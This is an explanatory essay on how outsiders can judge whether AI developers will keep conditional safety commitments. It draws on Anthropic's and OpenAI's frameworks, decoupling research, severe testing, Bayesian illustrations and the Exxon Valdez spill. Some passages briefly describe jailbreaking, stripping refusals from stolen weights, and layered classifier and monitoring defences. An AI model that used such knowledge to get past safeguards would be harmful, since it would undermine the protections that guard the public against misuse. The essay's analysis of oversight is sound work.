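# How to tell whether an AI developer will keep an if-then safety commitment before its capability threshold is reached

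## Conditional safety commitments and the gap between policy and practice

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By the time Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on the idea for the Carnegie Endowment a year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have something similar by the 2025 AI summit in France. These promises were voluntary. Until one of its models reaches the stated level, a developer has to do little beyond testing, so outsiders have little conduct from which to judge whether it will keep its word.

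### The case for a conditional promise

In 2023 Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define policies of this kind and argue for them in public, and he had since privately encouraged companies to adopt them. He argues that the best models of 2024 probably could not give a novice serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, but that later models might, and that this ability could arrive faster than anyone could build protection against it. Putting heavy safeguards on every model at once would slow a great deal of harmless work, while waiting for proof of danger might leave developers no time to prepare. Under a conditional commitment, the safeguards apply only to models that pose the risk, and the developer knows in advance what it must have ready.

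Karnofsky worked through one example in detail. Suppose someone has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and a model's advice could give them a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. If the developer can't meet these conditions, it should neither deploy nor store the model. Both conditions are needed because users can "jailbreak" a model, or talk it past its trained refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

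If-then commitments appeal to developers partly because people who disagree about AI can sign the same text. Someone who expects dangerous models soon also expects to need the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models are distant or will never arrive expects to pay for little more than evaluations. This makes agreement easier, but it also makes a company's signature weaker evidence that it will keep the commitment, because a company that believes the threshold is far away gives up almost nothing by promising to act when it gets there.

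Karnofsky conceded that he did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he thought success would depend on outside auditors and eventually on regulation. He doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. He also saw that careful developers might bind themselves while careless ones raced ahead, so he accepted "escape clauses", which let a company drop its commitment if a rival outside the system is close to building more capable models. The provision is sensible, but it adds another judgement that the company makes about itself.

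### The parts of a real commitment

To turn an if-then commitment into policy, a company must set a capability threshold, choose an evaluation that measures models against it, and formally decide whether a model has reached it (the "determination"). It must also specify the required safeguards and when it may make exceptions or amend the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a Deployment Standard to guard against misuse of a model and a Security Standard to guard against theft of its weights. When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic held all its existing models to ASL-2. It first applied ASL-3 later that month. Four thresholds called for stronger protection. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 covered help to people with basic technical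 training, and CBRN-4 covered help to state weapons programmes. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely, and AI R&D-5 if it could speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing the risk.

Under Anthropic's CBRN-3 commitment, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year. The public can't tell how much help counts as significant. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific level, and it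 kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

Anthropic's evaluation process had two stages. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of progress in drawing performance out of models. If so, a full assessment followed, ideally finished within about a month. Staff had to map the likely routes to harm, test the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and forecast how far results might improve before the next round.

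The commitment put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. Anthropic foresaw that it might spend a substantial period applying ASL-3 safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to CBRN-3. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies the required safeguards without deciding that a model has reached the threshold.

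The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, made the determination after reading a report on the model's capabilities. Before a deployment, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, but neither the board nor the Trust had a vote at this stage.

Anthropic had to show by red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as a malicious user would, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent and seriously dangerous help from any generally available version. It did not specify how long these tests should last or what result would count as a pass. It also had to be well protected against criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, though not against state programmes that specifically targeted it. It expected this security work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.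 If the safeguards weren't ready on time, the same two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if security was the problem, delete its weights. It also had to pause the training of any comparable or stronger model until the Security Standard was in place.

Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions, though they were narrower than a general escape clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk, on the reasoning that Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could also amend the policy through an ordinary process in which the chief executive and the Responsible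 Scaling Officer proposed a change, the board approved it in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic published the new text before it took effect.

The same two officers judged whether a model was safely below the threshold, whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether a stopgap would be adequate, and they also drafted amendments to the policy. A reader of the policy can therefore predict the company's conduct only as well as they can predict those two officers' judgement. This arrangement is not evidence of bad faith, since somebody has to do these jobs.

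Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability opens a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before it released a model with a High capability, and during development of a model with a Critical capability, whether or not it planned to release it. Staff ran automated tests with preset warning scores and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by the company's leadership. The group weighed the evidence and made a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who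 made the decision and could do so without the group's involvement. The board could reverse that decision. OpenAI could also lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirmed this, announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival, and did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's had no general rule that an unclear result must be treated as a crossing. Its committee could find that a model had crossed a threshold, find that it had not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI did commit to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, and to add safeguards for models that it forecast to reach Critical. It had not yet worked out the safeguards for the Critical level, and in all three categories the policy was to "halt further development" until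 it had specified them. Because OpenAI would write the terms for ending the halt, the halt could be very long or very short.

### Decoupling

Sociologists have long studied whether organisations act on documents like these, and they usually call a lasting gap between formal policy and actual conduct "decoupling". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because society expects a responsible organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But the expected procedures often conflict with each other or with the day's work, and close inspection would put those conflicts on public record. Managers therefore inspect less, leave goals vague and delegate to professionals. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore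 data on cure rates. Staff and the public mostly go along with this because they assume good faith and overlook anomalies.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, looked directly for a gap between policy and practice in large US corporations. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these corporations came under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some carried the programmes out, while others left them largely symbolic.

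By February 2026, governments in California, New York and the European Union had started to require AI developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced version 3.0 of its own policy. Once everyone expects a serious AI company to have such a document, having one is weak evidence about what the company does.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In a policy–practice gap, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In a means–ends gap, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve its purpose. They argued that the means–ends gap had become more prevalent and consequential because growing demands for accountability push organisations to follow their policies, including in fields where it is hard to tell whether the practice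 works. They expected such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals.

A policy's label can hide large differences in content. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco. Of these nonprofits, 93 had a strategic plan or were drafting their first, and the documents they called strategic plans were remarkably diverse. The researchers also traced the gap between policy and practice to two separate causes, a lack of will and a lack of capacity.

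Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 standard is a mild AI example of a gap between policy and practice. In May 2025 the company expected the CBRN-4 capability threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards and planned to say more about them in a future update. Nine months later it described its higher levels as still largely undefined and restructured the policy. Anthropic had set no date for the update, and its firm duty was to specify the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold, so this was an unfulfilled plan, not a proven breach. The company explained that robust protection at those levels might be impossible without collective action, and that it did not want to define the levels in a way that made compliance easy.

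OpenAI's framework provides a clearer example of a means–ends gap. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower with their safeguards on, which it checked by re-running its capability tests on the safeguarded model. In the change log of version 2, OpenAI called that approach flawed. It did not say why, but the likely reason is that a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though anyone who gets past the refusals can still reach that knowledge. A developer could therefore run every such test on schedule and learn little about whether its safeguards would withstand an attack. Version 2 replaced the method with a separate assessment of how well each safeguard works.

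Either kind of gap can arise without anyone lying. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, compared 17 multinational firms, matched by industry, that had all adopted social responsibility policies but differed in how fully they carried them out. They drew on 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about the firm's practices, gaps between policy and practice tended to be deliberate and depended on what managers thought was in the firm's interest. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, gaps tended to emerge unplanned, as managers interpreted the situation differently and each did what seemed sensible locally.

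Both conditions plausibly hold for AI developers, since outsiders see little of their internal testing, and the public wants safety while governments and investors want speed. The study therefore gives no reason to presume either deceit or muddle. But Crilly and colleagues noted that secrecy can hurt a sincere firm, because outsiders can't tell it apart from insincere ones. Such a firm has a reason to give outsiders access or to seek meaningful certification.

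Researchers in all these studies could compare a firm's policy with its conduct. Investigators could check whether a firm had bought back its shares, and rating agencies had scored the multinationals on what they did. The central promise of an if-then commitment can't be checked this way until the threshold is reached, so outsiders need other evidence to detect decoupling before then. In 2024, for example, a developer that had not built ASL-3 safeguards was in full compliance if its models did not yet need them, whatever it would have done once they did.

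## What can be learned from a commitment whose condition has not been met

Until one of its models reaches the capability threshold, a developer has not broken its promise to put safeguards in place, whether it has them ready, hopes to build them in time, or never intends to pay for them.

Lottery promises work the same way. Nearly everyone who has promised to share their winnings with a friend has an unbroken promise, because they never won. In elementary logic, "if P, then Q" even counts as true whenever P is false. But the friend would like to know what the person would do with the money, and years of losing tickets are no guide to that. Outsiders are in the friend's position when they ask what a developer would do if its model reached a threshold. The argument has four steps:

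1. A developer can break a conditional promise only while the condition holds.
2. Until then, a developer that means to keep the promise and one that doesn't will both have a clean record.
3. If an observation is equally likely from either kind of developer, it gives no reason to think that one is dealing with the sincere kind.
4. So a clean record before the threshold gives no reason to expect that the developer will keep its promise afterwards.

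This conclusion applies only to the safeguards required once the condition is met. Anthropic and OpenAI also took on duties that applied at once, such as testing their models. A developer that skips those tests has broken a promise, and outsiders can hold that against it. The argument also assumes that the condition has not been met, which outsiders can't check for themselves. They know only that the developer hasn't announced crossing the threshold, and it might avoid doing so by testing half-heartedly or interpreting its results generously.

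### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, has built a theory of evidence on a similar idea. Mayo (2019) writes in *Severe Testing* that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people retain it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, defines severity as the probability that a test would have found evidence against a claim if the claim were false. A claim passes severely if it passes a test for which this probability is high.

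Before the trigger is reached, a developer has no opportunity to break its promise to apply the required safeguards, so its clean record is a test of zero severity for the claim that it will apply them. Likewise, five years of silence from a smoke alarm in a house without smoke don't show that the alarm works. Pressing its test button would be a more severe test, though it would check only the battery and the siren.

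Mayo also warns that researchers who dredge their data or pick out their best results will often report effects that don't exist. Their claims seem to have passed a demanding test, but they would probably have found something to report even if there were no effect. A developer gains a similar advantage if it can revise its requirement once it knows how hard it would be to comply. Scientists try to guard against these practices in research by preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before they see the data. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) disputes that this helps readers judge severity when researchers may deviate from the plan. The same doubt applies to a published safety framework that its developer may amend.

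On Mayo's account, even a severe test supports only local claims, tied to the context of the experiment. If a developer applies costly safeguards against biological misuse, outsiders learn something about that commitment but much less about whether the developer would halt development over a cyber capability. Some critics object that this piecemeal approach makes broad theories hard to support, because a theory is less likely to pass all of its tests than any single one. "This developer keeps its safety commitments" is such a theory. A developer with a 90% chance of keeping each of five independent commitments has only a 59% chance of keeping them all.

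Mayo distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. Someone who has worked with a company's leaders for years may be 90% confident that they'll keep their word, and may be right, but the company's clean record adds nothing to that confidence because the commitment's condition has not yet been met.

### Cheap promises

Making a promise can itself be evidence of a developer's sincerity, if an insincere developer would have had too much to lose by making it. Economists call this costly signalling. A money-back guarantee costs a shop little if its goods work and a great deal if they break, so offering one is some evidence that the goods work. If the guarantee cost both kinds of shop the same, both would offer it and customers would learn nothing from it.

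Publishing an if-then commitment does little to distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones, because both gain goodwill and neither has to pay for the safeguards yet. The promise is, if anything, easier for an insincere developer to make, since it expects at worst the embarrassment of backing out, while a sincere developer expects to pay for the safeguards someday. A developer could make its promise a better signal by accepting a larger penalty for breaking it, such as legal liability. The penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is mostly reputational, and it is smaller still if outsiders can't tell that the developer has broken its word.

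### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone who is choosing between two explanations. It is a different tool from severe testing. Mayo stresses in a 2022 blog post, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), that severe testing considers alternative hypotheses but isn't a comparative account, whereas the calculation here compares a sincere developer with an insincere one and nothing else. For any observation E,

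P(sincere given E) = P(E if sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ [P(E if sincere) × P(sincere) + P(E if insincere) × P(insincere)].

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer is sincere. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the outsider observes | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
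|---|---|---|---|
| A clean record before the trigger | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Compliance after a costly trigger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| The same compliance, where the developer could first amend the requirement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Silence after capabilities have clearly grown | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |

Before the threshold is reached, a developer that would keep its commitment and one that would break it are both certain to have a clean record, so the record doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. However long it gets, it gives a sceptic who sees a 20% chance that the developer will keep its commitment no reason to revise that estimate, and the same is true for an optimist who sees an 80% chance.

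Compliance is stronger evidence of sincerity once the condition has been met and keeping the commitment requires a sacrifice. Suppose the sincere developer then complies with a probability of 0.9, since it might still fail through lack of time or skill. The insincere one complies with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because its staff or the press would make refusal too painful. Seeing the developer comply would raise the undecided outsider's belief in its sincerity from 50% to 75% (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15)), and the sceptic's from 20% to 43%. A second, independent test of the same quality would take the undecided outsider to 90%. Failure to comply would be stronger evidence than compliance. Its probabilities are 0.1 for the sincere developer and 0.7 for the insincere one, so a single failure would lower the undecided outsider's belief from 50% to about 13%.

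Suppose the insincere developer can amend the requirement before it applies. It still complies with the original text 30% of the time, but in another 50% of cases it first weakens the requirement to something it was willing to do anyway. It now complies 80% of the time, almost as often as the sincere developer, so seeing it comply should raise the outsider's estimate that the developer is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If the outsider can confirm that the developer met the original requirement, compliance regains most of its value as evidence, because the insincere developer still does that only 30% of the time.

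The developer in the last row has not formally broken its commitment, but its silence counts against it. Capabilities have clearly grown, and it has said nothing about where its model stands. A sincere developer might stay quiet because it has tested the model and thinks it falls well short of the threshold. More often, though, it would publish its determination or apply the safeguards as a precaution. An insincere developer has more reason to avoid the subject. If the developer publishes an assessment explaining why its model falls short, it isn't silent, and outsiders can judge its reasons. The inference also requires that capabilities have clearly grown, and an outsider who has only the developer's own test results may not know how much they have grown.

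### Share buybacks that companies announced

There are too few AI developers, and too few triggers so far, to replace these numbers with measured ones. Measurements do exist for share buybacks, the corporate example of decoupling mentioned earlier. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, the companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Corporate staff drew up each plan, the board approved it, and the company released parts of it to the press. A plan stated how many shares the company might buy but not when it would buy them.

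For each of the five years after a company adopted a plan, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares it bought by the number available that year under the plan. The average was 9%. They also found that, under plans from the previous ten years, companies had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought.

Investors kept rewarding buyback announcements. *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* notes that a company's share price usually rises when it announces a buyback, and that many researchers explain the rise as a response to a signal. US companies are not allowed to knowingly announce a larger buyback than they expect to make, but the rise in price gives them a reason to do so. Separately, Westphal and Zajac found no evidence that the stock market responded less favorably to new announcements as unfulfilled ones accumulated. In this market, announcements that were easy to make kept their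 value as signals for years after outsiders could have checked whether companies followed through.

Westphal and Zajac found that companies with buyback plans bought back fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured this power partly by how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors and how many directors had joined later. Companies also bought back fewer shares when they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own plans. The same was true of companies that had fallen short on a related promise by adopting incentive plans for their executives and then granting few of the promised shares.

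These patterns were statistically significant but small. When the index of the chief executive's power was one point higher, about one standard deviation, yearly purchases were 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9%. Someone judging an AI developer could reasonably adjust their starting belief based on its governance and past conduct, but these results would justify only a small adjustment. Companies with more institutional investors also bought less, even though such investors were among those demanding buybacks, so pressure to adopt a policy evidently didn't ensure that anyone followed up on it.

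The comparison fails because buyback plans had no condition to meet, so a company could start buying shares on the day it announced a plan. Low purchases don't prove bad faith, because the plans had no deadlines and a company might have needed the money for a price war or a lawsuit. Westphal and Zajac acknowledged this but argued that such unexpected events were unlikely to explain a pattern across hundreds of companies. They did not report how many plans led to no purchases. The 9% is a yearly rate of purchase, so it can't replace the 0.3 in the table, which is the chance that an insincere developer complies.

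### Oil-spill plans and the Exxon Valdez

An oil-spill plan is closer in form to an if-then commitment, since it sets out what a company will do if a spill occurs. On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska that July to investigate. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares the response with the plan of Alyeska, a company that represented the Alaska pipeline's seven owners and had promised to respond first to any spill in the Sound.

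Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted, over Alyeska's strong objections, that the plan cover a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons). Alyeska wrote that so large a spill was "highly unlikely" and gave it about two pages of detail. The company assumed calm seas, light winds, good visibility and flawless communication among the many agencies involved. It expected to recover half the oil at sea and to leave about 5% in the environment.

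The weather was good for the first two days, but the response still failed. Alyeska had only one barge that could carry boom, the floating barrier that contains oil, and workers had unloaded the boom because the barge was due for replacement. Reloading it delayed the barge by ten hours. Responders needed nearly 500,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but had 4,000 on hand. On the third day, 70-mile-an-hour winds stopped ships and aircraft from working near the tanker.

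Alyeska's plan included a scenario for a large spill that Skinner and Reilly (1989), in their report to the President, *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, called "remarkably similar" to the real one. Alyeska aimed to respond within five hours, but the first equipment took more than ten hours to arrive, and by then over 10 million gallons were in the water. The company had also held several of the drills that its plan required. After one, a reviewer pointed out that Alyeska's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill to direct the work. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, the coordinator did not go to the site with the Coast Guard. A drill can test a commitment fairly severely before its condition is met, but it does little good if the company ignores the result.

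In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke calls plans like this "fantasy documents", which have no chance of working but reassure the public and the organisation itself that someone is in control. The plans for Prince William Sound were guesses based on mostly unsuccessful clean-ups of smaller spills. In 2010, after another huge spill, Clarke wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press) that nobody had ever recovered even 20% of the oil from a spill on open water. If he is right, Alyeska's figure of 50% was implausible when it was written.

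Yet the pipeline had operated for 12 years without a catastrophic spill, and Clarke suggested that this had created a false sense of security. That record was some evidence about how often tankers run aground, but none about how well Alyeska would clean up after a spill, which was the purpose of the plan.

Clarke did not think greed was an adequate explanation. State officials had approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had cut back its own monitoring of tankers. When the admiral who would later oversee the clean-up heard the news, he called it impossible, because "we have the perfect system". An AI developer can also believe its own promise and be unable to keep it, and a clean record can't reveal this any better than it can reveal insincerity. The Bayes calculation includes such developers in the 10% of sincere developers that fail to comply, but for an untested safeguard the share could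 be far higher.

In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) complained that Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents affect how an organisation works. In some passages Clarke treats them as having no effect, and in others as making disaster more likely because people who believe in the plan become less vigilant. Guillén suspected that they do make disaster more likely. If that is right, an empty AI safety commitment would be more dangerous than none, but neither writer offers a measurement that would settle the question.

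Alyeska is an imperfect comparison for an AI developer, because the developer decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Everyone could see the oil on the water, so Alyeska could not avoid the test by denying that there had been a spill. A developer can also avoid the test more honourably, by holding a model back until the safeguards work, whereas Alyeska could not postpone the spill. Cleaning up that much oil may have been impossible for anyone, and at least some AI safeguards are probably easier than that. A dozen selected cases also cannot give a failure rate, and Guillén notes that Clarke himself describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

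### Preparation before the trigger

Besides a developer's clean record, outsiders can look for evidence that it is preparing to keep its commitment. Strong safeguards can take a long time to build, so a developer that means to have them ready must start before the trigger. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that one benefit of if-then commitments is that a company can forecast when its models will become dangerous and give its teams the resources to be ready by then. He quoted Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams had "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time.

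Alyeska's staffing also gave evidence in advance. The company had once employed a group whose only job was to prepare for spills and respond to them, but in the early 1980s it gave the group other main duties. Sometimes reading a plan is enough to find a flaw before the plan is needed. Guillén retells Clarke's story of the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which members of Congress examined in the early 1980s. They asked who among the survivors would be in a position to write letters or pay bills.

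Before a trigger, outsiders can learn something from a developer's visible preparations, but only to the extent that sincere and insincere developers would prepare differently. They learn nothing from its clean record. Hiring security staff also protects trade secrets, so an insincere developer might well do it. If a sincere developer does so with a probability of 0.9 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.6 (illustrative figures), seeing the hiring raises a 50% belief in sincerity to 60%, and seeing none lowers it to 20%. These inferences hold only when the threshold is fairly close, because a sincere developer has little reason to build safeguards many years early.

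Preparation is also better evidence that a developer can keep its commitment than that it will. A developer with finished safeguards can still decide that its model falls short of the threshold, or weaken the requirement before it applies. But once it has paid for the safeguards, complying costs less, so even a reluctant developer is more likely to comply.

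## What can be checked before a threshold is reached

Before a threshold is reached, an outsider can check whether a developer keeps the duties that already apply to it, whether its next safeguards will be ready in time, whether it meets its own goals by the dates it set, and whether anyone independent confirms its account. These checks are in rough order from least to most informative.

### Duties that already apply

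An outsider can often tell from dates and documents alone whether a developer has kept its unconditional duties, such as testing models at set intervals, publishing reports and recording breaches.

In October 2024, a year after its first RSP took effect, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest evaluations 3 days after the three-month deadline.
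- It had changed the tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without amending the policy that specified them, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some of its evaluations lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

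The late tests matter least. Weak testing methods are more worrying because a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities may pass a threshold without noticing, and then it won't know that the required safeguards are due. Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own compliance.

Anthropic's remedies matter as much as its lapses. It extended the testing interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of well. It also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, clarified the ambiguous rule, and began to track gaps in its testing methods. These changes may all be sensible, but a developer that relaxes a requirement after missing it will have a better compliance record next time even if its behavior hasn't improved.

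A dispute in 2026 showed that outsiders can struggle to tell whether a developer has kept even a simple duty. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, required the company to publish Risk Reports, which are regular accounts of the dangers its models pose. Between reports, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than any in the last report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on the day the policy took effect, and published its discussion of that model's risks on 7 April, when it announced the model.

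The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that publishing on 7 April was probably too late, because many of Anthropic's launch partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. In the document that accompanied the model, Anthropic cited its duty to publish when it releases a more capable model, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment. But that release only extended access to about 40 more organisations. If it counted, the earlier release to partners such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase should have counted too.

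According to the post, it is less certain that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline. If the company had made its determination on the first day of internal use, the discussion would have been due on 25 March. But Anthropic had set no deadline for the determination and never plainly said whether Mythos met the condition.

One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use the model, and the public couldn't. Another was tired of what they saw as a pattern of Anthropic implying a promise and later retreating to the exact wording. None of the replies identifiably came from Anthropic. The charge is plausible but unproven, because the policy did not define the term it depends on. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the 30 days still start only when Anthropic makes its own determination.

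The absence of published breaches is poor evidence that there were none, because outsiders may not hear about them. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives an update every quarter. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it may choose whether to tell the public.

### Why cheap duties reveal little about costly ones

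Producing a risk report takes some staff time, while holding back a finished model could lose a company months of revenue and its lead over rivals. A developer that would break its promise to hold back a model still has good reason to keep its promise to produce risk reports, because doing so earns trust in the meantime.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a sincere developer has a 95% chance of publishing a report on time and an insincere one has an 85% chance. Publication on time would raise a 50% belief in the developer's sincerity to only 53%, while a missed deadline would lower it to 25%. Ten reports published on time would raise the belief from 50% to about 75% if they were independent tests, but they aren't, because one competent compliance team could produce all ten, whatever the chief executive would do when a launch was at stake.

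The post about Mythos argues, on the contrary, that getting easy things right predicts getting hard things right. Its reasoning is that Anthropic's staff will one day face much harder judgements than what counts as a public deployment, under similar or worse time pressure. This is a good argument about competence, since a company that can't follow a checklist will probably also mishandle a complicated safeguard. But a company could follow every checklist and still refuse to give up revenue, so its record on easy duties is better at revealing disorganisation than at showing whether it would accept that loss.

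Expensive choices are more informative, even when no rule requires them. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's conduct, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of such choices, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biological content. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi agreed that these choices had cost the company a great deal, but thought that considerations other than safety had compelled several of them. An assessor should likewise ask what the company would have done if it had no concern for safety.

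### Readiness

To judge whether a developer could keep its promise, an assessor can ask whether the developer has specified the next level's safeguards, assigned people to build them and tested them. The assessor then needs to consider whether any remaining work can be finished before a model is likely to reach the threshold.

In October 2024, about seven months before it first applied ASL-3 protections, Anthropic published its plans for them. It described four layers of defence against misuse:

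1. Access controls would vary with the user. Vetted partners, such as safety testers, could have some safeguards adjusted.
2. Classifiers, which are separate models trained to spot harmful content, would scan prompts and answers in real time. They would update their score as each answer was being written, so that ordinary users noticed little delay.
3. Slower monitoring would run in the background. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
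4. A response team would look for new jailbreaks, patch them and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic also listed 17 kinds of security control. For example, more than one person would have to authorise access to model weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders. It said many of these measures were already in place.

Anthropic's ASL-3 plans were specific enough for an outsider to check later whether it had built what it described. Its teams were already working on the deployment safeguards, although it did not say how many people were involved. But it called the plans non-binding and gave no completion date or test results. The RSP itself set the standard for the finished defences, requiring any generally available system to pass intensive red-teaming. A careful reader in 2024 could have concluded that Anthropic was seriously preparing for ASL-3, but not that the safeguards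 would work or be ready in time. The same reader would have found nothing comparable for ASL-4.

The higher levels are harder to prepare for. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that a model able to automate AI research might call for protection against theft by states, and that such protection might not be technically possible. METR advises companies on these policies, so Painter knows them well but also has a stake in their success. Experts disagree about how long any company could hold out against a determined state. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the report's highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

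Developers may also have too few staff to keep their commitments. According to Painter, some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the security requirements might require the whole team to stop all other work. Painter also thought developers were quite likely to feel pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival was crossing them. If that happens, he wants them to admit that they are no longer managing the risk adequately, so that governments can step in.

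A missing plan can therefore mean different things at different levels. A developer with no plan for safeguards that its competitors already operate probably lacks the will or the staff. If it has no plan for stopping a major state's intelligence service, perhaps nobody could write a credible one, and the mistake was making the promise. More encouragingly, Painter reported that, in his experience, companies with if-then policies hire more security and safety staff than they otherwise would, because managers realise that this work could one day delay their next model.

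### Dated goals

A developer can miss a dated goal before any model becomes dangerous, so such a goal is more useful to an outsider than a purely conditional promise. Anthropic began publishing dated goals when it restructured its policy in February 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets targets for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will openly grade, rather than hard commitments. *Previous goals* (2026) archives superseded versions, so readers can compare each result with the original wording.

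| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention policies | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
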